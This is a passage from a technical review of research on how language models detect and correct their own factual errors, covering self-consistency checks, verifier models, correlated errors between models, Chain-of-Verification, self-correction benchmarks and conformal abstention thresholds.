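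Some of this agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options in 48 questions, the content of GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same across orders for only 56% of the questions. A model that repeatedly chooses "C" may be responding partly to the answer's position, which repeating the question with the options in the same order can't reveal.

Reasoning may also make errors more repetitive. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, which changes how the model answers but not its weights. Each model answered every problem eight times. The measure was the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match:

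C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) ÷ [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong answers, and nₐ is the number that give answer a. If eight wrong answers split into groups of five, two and one, C is (20 + 2 + 0) ÷ 56, or 0.39.

Reasoning raised C in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five sets of problems. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, C rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger one. Nine comparisons had enough problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning, and on those problems C was higher with reasoning in all nine. The increase therefore isn't just due to reasoning leaving only the hardest problems unsolved.

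However, reasoning also made the models wrong much less often. The smaller model gave at least two wrong answers to 117 of the 500 problems without reasoning, but to only 25 with it. The remaining errors are harder for a consistency check to catch. The tests covered mathematics and multiple-choice questions, so they don't show whether reasoning has the same effect when a model can't recall a fact such as someone's birthday.

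The cause of self-consistent errors is still unclear. Tan and colleagues suggest that they come from common misconceptions in the training text or biases from later training, but they tested neither explanation. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that models that applied concepts more consistently across related prompts were also more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed. This held even after the researchers accounted for the models' benchmark scores.

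### Errors that another wording can fix

Rewording a question can correct an error that repeating it does not, as when ChatGPT misjudged the prime number 3691. Kim and colleagues, who want to reserve "hallucination" for confident errors, used this to sort errors into types. They put questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They then repeated each question in up to 30 paraphrases, with different instructions and sampling settings, and without adding any hints. They gave each question that the model had first got wrong one of three labels:

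- **Semantic illusion:** at least one version of the question produced the right answer.
- **Confabulation:** every version produced a confident wrong answer.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no version produced the right answer, but at least one produced "I don't know" or a hedged guess.

The term "Moses illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people often answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's.

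About ten paraphrases gave mostly the same labels as all 30. Kim and colleagues then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, giving each method only the original question. The seven methods that use some measure of the model's uncertainty corrected an average of 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected and 3.9% of the confabulations they detected. Methods that brought in outside knowledge corrected more confabulations, about 20%.

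The difference in detection depended on whether the model had a chance to admit ignorance. In one version of the test, the researchers told the model only to give a short answer. In another, they also invited it to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The table shows how common each type of error was and how often the seven methods missed it.

| Type of error | Share of errors, no invitation (%) | Missed (%) | Share of errors, with invitation (%) | Missed (%) |
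|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62 | 35.6 | 64 | 35.9 |
| Confabulation | 36 | 34.2 | 4 | 50.4 |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2 | 22.9 | 32 | 30.8 |

Without the invitation, the methods missed persistent errors about as often as fixable ones. With the invitation, they missed half of the persistent errors, but few were left. Most had moved to the third type, because one "I don't know" among all the versions was enough to change the label. This suggests that for many of the persistent errors, the model was guessing and could sometimes detect that it was.

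Multiplying the columns shows that, out of 100 errors in the test with the invitation, the methods would miss about 23 semantic illusions, 10 cases of expressed uncertainty and 2 confabulations. An individual confabulation is the hardest to catch, but most of the errors these methods miss are ones that another wording could fix. These figures are averages over seven very different methods. The standard deviation of the 50.4% figure is 33.5 points, so some methods did much better or worse.

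A right answer to one paraphrase is also weak evidence that the model knows the fact. For a typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered only 17% of the 30 paraphrases correctly and Llama 13%. A model with an independent 10% chance of guessing each answer would get at least one of ten paraphrases right 65% of the time. Some semantic illusions may therefore be lucky guesses by a model that lacks the fact. Kim and colleagues warn that the labels depend on which paraphrases they tried, and that trying more can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse.

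### Two meanings of "confabulation"

Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for a wrong answer that changes arbitrarily from sample to sample, and *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) uses the word the same way. Kim and colleagues instead use it for a confident error that no rewording fixes. The table shows how the different terms apply to four kinds of confident error.

| Same question repeated | Question reworded | Tan and colleagues | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
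|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer | Still wrong | Self-consistent error | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| Same wrong answer | Sometimes right | Self-consistent error | Not a confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| Different wrong answers | Still wrong | Inconsistent error | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Answers vary | Sometimes right | Inconsistent error | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |

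Both meanings include the errors in the third row. If DeepSeek-V3 gave a different wrong birthday for Kalai under every wording, semantic entropy would have a good chance of catching the error even though no paraphrase would fix it. A persistent error therefore need not be self-consistent, which helps explain why the detectors in the rephrasing test caught many confabulations. Only repeating the question is likely to miss the errors in the first two rows, but rewording it may catch those in the second.

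### Certain and wrong about a known fact

The second row includes facts that the model knows. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for errors on such facts in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. They extended the earlier test, in which a model had to answer a plain question correctly six times, and then put the known questions into one of two longer prompts. These were the Alice-Bob prompt, with its typing errors and weaker student, and a child's request for help with a school project.

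When the model now gave a wrong answer, they measured its certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two likeliest tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from an equal number of wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors counted as certain by these thresholds.

Any imperfect measure will put some errors on the wrong side of its threshold, so that percentage alone isn't surprising. It is more telling that the same questions tended to produce high-certainty errors with both prompts. Simhi and colleagues divided the number of questions that produced such errors with both prompts by the number that did so with at least one. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, with token probability as the measure, this overlap was 27%, compared with about 4% for random sets of errors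 of the same size. With semantic entropy, it was 17%, compared with 3%.

The problem was worse in chat models. With the child's prompt, about a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the chat version's errors had one of at least 0.9. Of the certainty measures the researchers used to decide which answers to withhold, variation between samples missed the most errors.

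The model had answered the plain version of each question correctly six times, so asking it again in a new conversation would probably expose the error. Asking again would not catch falsehoods the model had learned as facts, which Simhi and colleagues deliberately excluded from their study.

### Testing how fragile an answer is

A developer with full access to a model can also examine a repeated answer from the inside. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, propose that true facts and repeated errors differ in how firmly the model's weights support them. A model learns a well-known fact from many texts, so a small disturbance should hardly affect it. They expect a memorised error to have narrower support, and test for this in four steps:

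1. The model answers the question, and a second program picks out the main name in the answer, such as "Christopher Nolan".
2. The software computes a gradient g, a list of numbers that shows how changes to the weights in the last layer would affect the probability of that name.
3. It adds random noise to the numbers that represent the question and computes a new gradient, g′.
4. It combines the two into a score:

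score = length of g × [1 − cos(g, g′)]

The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A gradient of length 2 with a cosine of 0.4 gives a score of 1.2, which suggests an error, while a gradient of length 0.5 with a cosine of 0.9 gives a score of 0.05.

In their main test of what they call stubborn errors, the researchers sampled five answers per question at temperature 1 and kept the questions whose answers mostly agreed. On three question sets and two Llama models, the gradient score had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.78, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 for semantic entropy. The advantage was large on SQuAD but small elsewhere. On Natural Questions with Llama-3-8B, the gradient score had an AUROC of 0.766, compared with 0.761 for the version of semantic entropy that counts answers.

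That last figure also shows that this test was less strict than the one by Tan and colleagues. If every answer in the set had been perfectly consistent, counting meanings would have given an entropy of zero each time and an AUROC of 0.5, so some of the answers must have varied.

The theory doesn't fully support the score either. The main theorem assumes the gradient is zero before noise is added. If that were true, the score would be zero for every answer, because one of its factors is the length of that gradient. The experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is. Liew and colleagues also warn that the score may flag true but rare facts, which a model may have memorised from only a few texts.

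### Asking a different model

If one model repeats an error, another may still give the right answer. Tan and colleagues looked at the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors and found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. They used this to improve their probe. A second model, the verifier, reads the question and the first model's answer, and a new probe reads the verifier's hidden states. The final score is a weighted average of the two probes' scores:

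score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × verifier's probe

When probes were trained and tested on the same question set, adding a verifier raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. The researchers chose the weight λ on separate questions. Adding the verifier is much faster than sampling ten answers from a second model because the verifier only reads the answer, but it requires labeled training answers and access to both models' hidden states.

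Much of the benefit of checking with a second model may come from using a larger one. On SciQ answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on that model had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B alone reached 0.874, and combining the two added only 0.005. When Qwen2.5-72B was the verifier, the best combination gave the Qwen2.5-7B probe zero weight. Anyone who can run a model of that size could ask it the question instead. Combining the original probe with Llama-3.2-3B, a small verifier from a different family, gave a smaller improvement, to 0.845.

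A second model can also help when only the text of the answers is available. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, first estimated how well a self-check could do by comparing samples. To get this estimate, they trained a neural network on the entailment scores between samples, using answers already marked right or wrong. The best existing methods came close to the estimated limit, which suggests that a new formula for comparing the same samples would add little, although the estimate depends on what the network could learn.

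Comparing the first model's samples with samples from a verifier model improved error detection. With Llama-3-70B as the verifier, AUROC rose by up to about 0.10 on SQuAD and TriviaQA and 0.07 on Natural Questions. Even a verifier weaker than the first model could help.

To save computation, Xue and colleagues propose calling the verifier only when the first model's samples partly agree. The method accepts the answer if the samples strongly agree and flags it if they strongly disagree. It therefore misses self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer across samples, even when the verifier would have caught them. Suppose a model names Sydney as Australia's capital in all ten samples, and the verifier would have answered Canberra in eight out of ten. The method accepts "Sydney" without calling the verifier.

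The saving was also fairly small. Keeping 95% of the improvement still required calling the verifier on 72% to 87% of questions, depending on the question set. This may be because some of the improvement comes from questions that the first model answers consistently.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence for this in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*. They compared five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten long-answer tasks. When a model's own answers varied little, the other models disagreed with it more on its wrong answers than on its right ones. Their method adds this disagreement to the usual measure of variation within one model, so it can flag an answer even if the model always repeats it. If a verifier can check only some answers, it might therefore be most useful on those that Xue and colleagues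 would accept without checking.

### When models make the same mistake

Checking an answer with a second model won't catch an error that both models make. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models choose the same wrong option in multiple-choice tests. In one collection of answers from 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

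Models should agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because people who write multiple-choice tests try to make some wrong options tempting. But this can't easily explain why some pairs of models agree much more than others. In both collections, more accurate models had more errors in common, even after the researchers accounted for their developers. Models from the same company also shared more errors, by about 2 percentage points in the first collection and 7 in the second. Choosing a verifier from another company may therefore help, but it doesn't make the two models' errors independent.

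The 60% here and the 9.6% in the study by Tan and colleagues are compatible, because they answer different questions. The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong. The 9.6% covers all of the first model's self-consistent errors, including those on which the second model was right. The share of errors that a verifier repeats is

repeated errors = share the verifier also gets wrong × chance that its wrong answer is the same

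If the verifier gets 40% of these questions wrong and chooses the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it will repeat 24% of the errors. An open question has many more possible wrong answers than a multiple-choice one, so two models that both get it wrong are less likely to give the same answer. Tan and colleagues also counted an error as repeated only if the second model consistently gave the same wrong answer.

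Overlap can be much higher between leading models on difficult questions. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10. If GPT-4.1 got about half of the 46 questions wrong, as it did in the larger test, Sonnet 4.6 repeated roughly four in ten of its errors. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7, the newest and largest of the three Claude models, chose the same wrong option on 6 of the 12 questions they both got wrong, which could be chance. Both companies' models tended to repeat these shared errors when sampled repeatedly, so neither a self-check nor a comparison between the two would reliably have caught them.

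Shared errors also affect tests in which one model, the judge, grades another without a reference answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that the judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it graded a wrong answer as correct whenever it made the same mistake. Most tests of self-checks largely avoid this problem by giving the judge the correct answer.

Sometimes the answer key is wrong. All four models in Ding's comparison got the same six questions wrong, and on one of those questions every model chose D although the key listed B. Ding notes that a minority of the questions seem to be ambiguous or mislabeled. Some apparent self-consistent errors may therefore be right answers, and a detector that accepts them loses points for a mistake in the test.

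## Does self-checking make the final answer more accurate?

A self-check only produces a score or a verdict, so improving the answer takes a further step. The model can revise the answer, the software can pick a different sample, or the user can get "I don't know" instead. Developers can also build the checking into the model's training. Accuracy then depends on how many errors the check finds and on what the next step does to the flagged answers, including correct ones flagged by mistake.

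Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, wrote this as a formula:

error rate afterwards = e × (1 − d × r) + (1 − e) × f × b

- e is the share of answers that are wrong at the start.
- d is the share of wrong answers that the check flags.
- r is the share of those flagged errors that the next step puts right.
- f is the share of right answers that the check flags.
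- b is the share of those that the next step turns into errors.

Suppose 20% of answers are wrong, and a check flags 70% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. If the next step fixes 90% of the flagged errors and makes 5% of the flagged right answers wrong, the error rate falls to about 8%. If it instead fixes 20% of the flagged errors and makes 30% of the flagged right answers wrong, the error rate rises to 22%, even though the check is the same.

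Polat and colleagues measured these rates on questions about chemicals, using Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B. A program checked the models' claims against scientific databases and gave a model the correct value whenever a claim failed the check. The models then fixed 80% to 97% of the flagged errors. But for formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements), the program flagged only 19% of the errors.

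The researchers therefore added a self-check that compared eight sampled answers. Where the software could extract a value, the self-check raised the share of errors flagged to about 95%, but the error rate did not fall. The self-check could not supply the right value, and only 46% of the flagged answers were correct after another attempt. It also flagged 94% of Claude's correct answers, because the sampled values varied even when the original answer was right.

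### Chain-of-Verification

One way to revise an answer is to have the model question its own draft. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, proposed four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that would check the facts in the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It rewrites the draft, using the new answers.

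In their example, ChatGPT lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg as politicians born in New York. When asked where each was born, it answers Chicago, Queens and Boston. It then keeps Trump in the final list and drops the other two.

In the simplest version, the model does steps 2 and 3 in a single prompt, where it can still see its draft and may repeat its mistakes. In a second version, the model answers each question in a separate prompt without seeing the draft. A third version adds a prompt in which the model compares each new answer with the draft before rewriting it. The table shows results for biographies by Llama 65B, an open model from 2023. The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from the averages in the first two.

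| Version | Supported claims (%) | Claims per biography | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 55.9 | 16.6 | ≈9.3 | ≈7.3 |
| Questions answered with the draft in view | 60.8 | 12.8 | ≈7.8 | ≈5.0 |
| Questions answered separately | 63.7 | 11.7 | ≈7.5 | ≈4.2 |
| Separate answers, then a comparison | 71.4 | 12.3 | ≈8.8 | ≈3.5 |

The best version removed about half of the unsupported claims, but it also lost about one supported claim for every two biographies, on average. The biographies became more reliable because they contained fewer false claims, even though the model did not recall more true ones.

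The loss of correct answers was larger when the model listed people from a given city and profession. Self-checking raised the share of names that were correct from 17% to 36%. Wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, and correct names fell from 0.59 to 0.38. Dhuliawala and colleagues describe the loss of correct names as relatively small, but it is more than a third of them. On questions with several short answers, self-checking recovered some missing facts, and the share of correct answers found rose from 38% to 46%.

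Open check questions, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", worked better than yes-or-no questions, because the model tended to agree with whatever claim a yes-or-no question contained.

### The dispute over self-correction

A simpler approach is to ask the model to review its answer, report any problems and try again. Early papers reported large gains from this. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some of those papers had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. They repeated the experiments with and without using the correct answers in this way. The table shows the models' accuracy in percent on HotpotQA questions answered from memory, multiple-choice common-sense questions and school maths problems.

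| Model and questions | First answer | One revision | Two revisions | Revising only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |

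The procedure in the last column requires an answer key, so it can't be used on new questions. Without the key, two rounds of revision lowered accuracy in every row. Accuracy fell most for GPT-3.5 on the common-sense questions, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the request to find problems pushed the model towards other plausible options. HotpotQA is the closest to ordinary factual questions, but the test used only 100 questions, so GPT-4's fall from 49% to 43% is a net loss of six correct answers.

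*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the literature up to May 2024 and found no major study in which a model reliably improved its answers on general tasks using only feedback it was prompted to give itself. It also criticised studies that used answer keys or started from a poor first prompt. If the request to revise contains instructions that the first prompt left out, the second answer will naturally be better. Huang and colleagues had demonstrated this on a task that required writing text with certain words. When the first prompt included the full instructions, the first answer scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

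Kamoi and colleagues count Chain-of-Verification as an exception, because a request for a list of politicians can be split into separate questions that are easier than the original. The two sets of results are largely compatible, since Dhuliawala and colleagues asked the model for specific facts without showing it the draft, while Huang and colleagues showed the model its answer and asked it to judge that answer.

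### Do newer models correct themselves?

Later tests are more favourable to revision, although mostly on tasks other than recalling facts. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of nine models, found that revision raised accuracy overall but made little difference on most tasks for DeepSeek-V3, which already corrects itself while writing its first answer.

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found the clearest gains on logic puzzles that ask for true and false values that satisfy a list of conditions. After revision, accuracy rose from 61% to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and from 76% to 94% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A model can check its solution to such a puzzle by substituting the values into the conditions, but it can't check a person's birthday this way.

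Their test closest to factual recall used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge and reasoning. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Wrong answers fixed (%) | Right answers broken (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 9.5 | 12.5 | 10 | 63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0 | 13.5 | 12 | 77 |
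| DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5 | 20.0 | 17 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.5 | 23.5 | 19 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2 | 35.4 | 16 | 27 |

Every model's accuracy rose, but four of the five changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones. Those four gained only because they started with so few right answers. If a question has five options, random picking scores 20%, so a model that starts at 11% can gain just by switching to another option at random. A model that started with 80% of its answers right, and that corrected and spoiled answers at the same rates as Flash Lite, would end with about 43%. Models would presumably spoil fewer right answers on easier questions, but the gains in this table are poor evidence that they can recognise their factual errors.

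Models may correct some errors without recognising them. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a Claude model detected only 10% of its errors but corrected 29% of them, apparently by solving the problem again. When prompted with its own guess about where the mistake was, it corrected only 13%. DeepSeek, the most accurate of the three models tested at 94%, corrected 17% of its errors. These rates don't account for any right answers that the models changed to wrong ones during revision.

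Polat and colleagues tested whether revising their answers makes 2026 models more accurate on factual questions. Asking the models to criticise and revise their answers changed the error rate for chemical formulas by at most one percentage point. For formation energies, it raised the error rate from 31% to 38%, correcting 35 wrong answers but making 55 correct ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification didn't improve any category either, probably because each question already asked for one specific fact and couldn't be broken into easier parts.

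### Telling the model which claims to fix

A model that is simply asked to revise its answer has to find the errors itself. Sampling more answers to the same question can help narrow down where the errors are. In *FactSelfCheck*, Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) write each claim in an answer as a triple, such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure), and score it by the share of sampled answers that don't support it. The yes/no version of SelfCheckGPT scores whole sentences in much the same way.

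The researchers asked GPT-4o to correct the GPT-3 biographies from the SelfCheckGPT test. One prompt contained only the biography, another added a list of suspicious sentences from SelfCheckGPT, and a third instead added a list of suspicious facts from the new method. GPT-4o then compared the corrected sentences with Wikipedia.

| Help given to GPT-4o | True sentences (%) | False sentences (%) | Declined (%) |
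|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 74 | 4 |
| List of suspicious sentences | 25 | 70 | 5 |
| List of suspicious facts | 31 | 64 | 5 |

Sawczyn and colleagues report these as increases of 10.6% and 35.5% in factual content over the first row. The larger increase, from the better list, was 8 percentage points, and nearly two thirds of the sentences were still false.

It is also unclear how much any of the three versions improved on the original text. Human annotators judged 27% of GPT-3's sentences accurate, more than the 23% in the first row. The two figures come from different judges, so the gap may mean little, but it suggests that the unaided revision did not improve accuracy. The researchers also set the cut-off for a suspicious fact using the same biographies, which favours the method. GPT-4o is a stronger model than GPT-3, so some corrections may draw on facts that GPT-3 lacked.

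### Recognising a fact without recalling it

Self-correction makes sense only if a model can judge some facts that it can't produce. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) show that this happens. They taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. During training, they regularly asked each model to name the cure and to say whether a proposed cure was right. The models learned to judge proposed cures before they could name the right one. After further training on unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to name the cure sooner than the ability to recognise it.

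GPT-5.4 shows a similar gap on the scores of basketball games from around 2013. It was right 50% of the time when asked for a score. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. If it judged a true score and a false score for the same game, and the two judgements were independent, it would accept only the true score in 70% of cases and only the false one in 2%. In the rest it would accept both or neither.

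That is clearly better than asking for the score directly, but someone has to propose the correct score first. The false scores in this test were also altered versions of real ones. When a model proposes its own candidates, its wrong answers are ones it already rates as likely, and Kadavath and colleagues found that models are worse at judging their own answers than at judging a smaller model's answers.

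Self-checking may also miss outdated claims, even when the model would give the current answer if asked. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models soon gave only the new answer but still accepted the old one as well.

### Choosing or merging sampled answers

Software can sample several answers to the same question from a model and, if the answers are short, choose the most common one. In Huang and colleagues' maths test, the most common of nine GPT-3.5 answers was right 88.2% of the time, compared with 83.0% when copies of the model debated and produced the same number of responses.

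Majority voting doesn't work for biographies, because no two sampled texts match. Universal Self-Consistency instead puts all the samples into one prompt and asks the model to choose the one that agrees most with the others. The chosen sample is not edited, so any errors in it remain.

Atomic Self-Consistency instead splits the samples into claims and groups those with the same meaning. It drops the groups that appear in few samples, and a model writes a new answer from the rest. Suppose five out of ten biographies mention a prize, four a birthplace and one a university. With a cut-off of three samples, the new biography would include the prize and the birthplace, even if no sample had mentioned both. It would leave out the university, which may be an invention or a true detail missing from the other samples.

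Integrative Decoding merges the samples while the model writes. The software makes several copies of the question and puts a different sampled answer in front of each. At every step it picks the token with the highest total

Σₖ log p(token | sample k, question, text so far)

A token has to be reasonably likely given each of the samples, so a detail that only one sample supports tends to be left out. This method and Atomic Self-Consistency suit long answers, and their developers have reported gains on them.

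All three methods rely on repetition as a sign of truth, so they won't remove a falsehood that appears in every sample. They also work only if at least one sample contains the right fact. In chemistry, Polat and colleagues found that ranking eight samples of a formation energy and keeping the best one lowered the error rate from 31% to 21%, so the right value was often among the samples. For the formulas of rare compounds, the samples disagreed but were typically all wrong. The disagreement caught 86% of the errors, but there was usually no correct formula to choose instead.

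### Leaving out doubtful claims

If the samples don't contain the right answer, the best remaining option is to say less. For example, if a biography has 20 claims, 14 of them true, and a self-check removes four false claims and one true one, 13 of the remaining 15 are true. Accuracy rises from 70% to 87%, but the biography still contains two false claims and has lost a true one.

Whether the shorter biography is better depends on how much the lost fact matters. For a reader who wanted 64 facts, the LongFact score, which combines precision with the number of facts wanted, would fall from 33.3% to 32.9%.

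The same trade-off applies to whole answers. *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule on TriviaQA for deciding when a model should answer. The model generates one greedy answer and several samples at temperature 1, then judges whether each sample names the same person, place or thing as the greedy answer. It answers if at least half do and declines otherwise.

With Gemma-2-9B, the rule cut wrong answers from 22% to 11% of questions, while correct answers fell only from 77% to 74%. With Llama-3.1-8B, wrong answers fell from 15% to 2%, but correct answers fell from 80% to 58%. Some of Llama's drop in correct answers may come from bad comparisons rather than real disagreement, because the researchers noticed that the smaller Llama and Qwen models often compared answers unreliably.

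### Setting the threshold from labelled examples

Requiring half of the samples to agree is an arbitrary choice. Conformal methods, a family of statistical techniques, choose the threshold from labelled examples and guarantee a limit on errors. Suppose a developer wants the model to give a wrong answer to no more than 5% of questions:

1. The developer collects n questions with known answers, runs the self-check on the model's answers and marks each answer right or wrong.
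2. For each possible threshold, the developer counts W, the number of wrong answers that the model would still give.
3. The developer picks the most permissive threshold for which (W + 1) ÷ (n + 1) is at most 0.05.

With 199 questions, W can be at most 9, because (9 + 1) ÷ (199 + 1) is exactly 5%. The 1 added to W allows for a wrong answer to the next question.

The guarantee requires the labelled questions and the new ones to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. They are not exchangeable if the developer's labelled questions are trivia and people then ask about rare diseases. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of labelled questions, so the threshold from one particular set may be somewhat too permissive.

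The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model declines to answer. If the model answers only 20% of all questions and gives wrong answers to 5% of all questions, a quarter of its answers are wrong.

The guarantee still holds when the self-check is poor, but the model declines more often. Suppose that for 8% of questions, a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample. These answers pass even the strictest agreement rule, so the model can keep wrong answers below 5% only by declining every question.

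Developers can also use the idea to remove claims from long answers. For each labelled answer, they find the most lenient threshold that leaves only true claims. With 99 answers, they sort the thresholds from most lenient to strictest and take the 90th. A new answer filtered with this threshold has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims. An answer with no claims left also meets this standard, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that the remaining text is useful.

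### Training a model to check itself

Sampling several answers to every question is slow. Altinisik and colleagues therefore trained models to do a check within a single response, a method they call VeriFY. They built the training examples from TriviaQA questions:

1. The model answers the question.
2. A larger model, Gemma-3-27B, writes a second question about the same fact from another angle.
3. The first model answers the second question without seeing its first answer.
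4. It answers the original question again, now with the second question and its answer in view.
5. The larger model judges whether the two answers to the original question agree. If they do, the example ends with the answer, and otherwise it ends with a refusal.

The researchers kept only examples in which a right first answer led to agreement or a wrong one led to disagreement. They then fine-tuned the model on the whole sequence, but left the wrong answers out of the training objective so that the model could use them as context without learning to produce them. After training, the model writes all the steps itself and no longer needs the marked answers or the larger model used in training.

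In one example, a model is asked who was US president when the first Peanuts cartoon appeared. It first answers Eisenhower, which is wrong. A second question leads it to the correct answer, Truman, which it repeats when asked the original question again. Because its two answers to the original question differ, the model declines to answer, so the check catches the error but the user doesn't get the correct answer the model found.

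The table compares one version of VeriFY with the sampling rule on TriviaQA. Each cell shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly and then the percentage it answered wrongly.

| Model | No check | Sampling rule | VeriFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.0 / 22.0 | 74.0 / 11.3 | 74.7 / 10.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.8 / 23.1 | 72.8 / 13.7 | 70.9 / 7.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9 / 14.8 | 58.4 / 2.1 | 75.8 / 9.7 |
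| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1 / 32.2 | 54.9 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 10.5 |

None of these models answered more questions correctly with VeriFY than without a check. For Gemma-2-9B, VeriFY gave slightly more right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones than the sampling rule. For Llama, it gave 17.4 more right answers per 100 questions than the sampling rule, but also 7.6 more wrong ones. The sampling rule is therefore the better choice for Llama if a wrong answer does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. For Qwen, the threshold is about 1.7 times.

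VeriFY's advantage also shrank on other questions. Altinisik and colleagues combined the accuracy of the answers a model gave and the share of known answers it still gave into a score out of 100. On HotpotQA, Gemma-2-9B scored 65.6 with sampling and between 65.3 and 66.1 with the three versions of VeriFY. VeriFY needs no extra samples, so it may still be worth using for its speed.

Another approach is to reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, mention work by Damani and colleagues that does this with reinforcement learning. A suitable reward is

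reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The subtracted term is the squared difference used in the Brier score, so a wrong answer loses 0.81 points at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the model earns most on average by stating q = p, and the average reward is then p². The model therefore does best when it gives the answer most likely to be right and is honest about how likely that is. The reward doesn't supply missing facts, so any gain in accuracy has to come from better use of what the model knows.

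Yang and colleagues trained models to decide before answering whether to attempt a problem or pass it to a stronger model. They let each model try every problem five times and used the results as labels. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B's decisions on maths problems scored 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while a check that compared five full answers scored 0.78. Ordinary fine-tuning on the bare labels left the models with only about a third of their original maths performance on average, whereas reinforcement learning preserved all of it. The tests covered maths and science problems, so they don't show whether this training can teach a model to predict which names or dates it will get wrong.

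Models can also be trained to self-correct without marked answers. Kamoi and colleagues describe work in which a model generates solutions to reasoning problems and then trains on those that match the majority answer. With factual questions, this could easily reinforce errors. Suppose a model names Sydney as Australia's capital in six samples out of ten and Canberra in four. Training on the majority answer would make "Sydney" more frequent, until all ten samples agreed and a later self-check accepted it.

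### When looking the fact up works better

A source can supply a fact the model lacks. In *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up version of OpenAI's SimpleQA test, leading models scored almost perfectly once they could use tools. But every SimpleQA question comes with a web page that contains the answer, so the test is unusually well suited to search.

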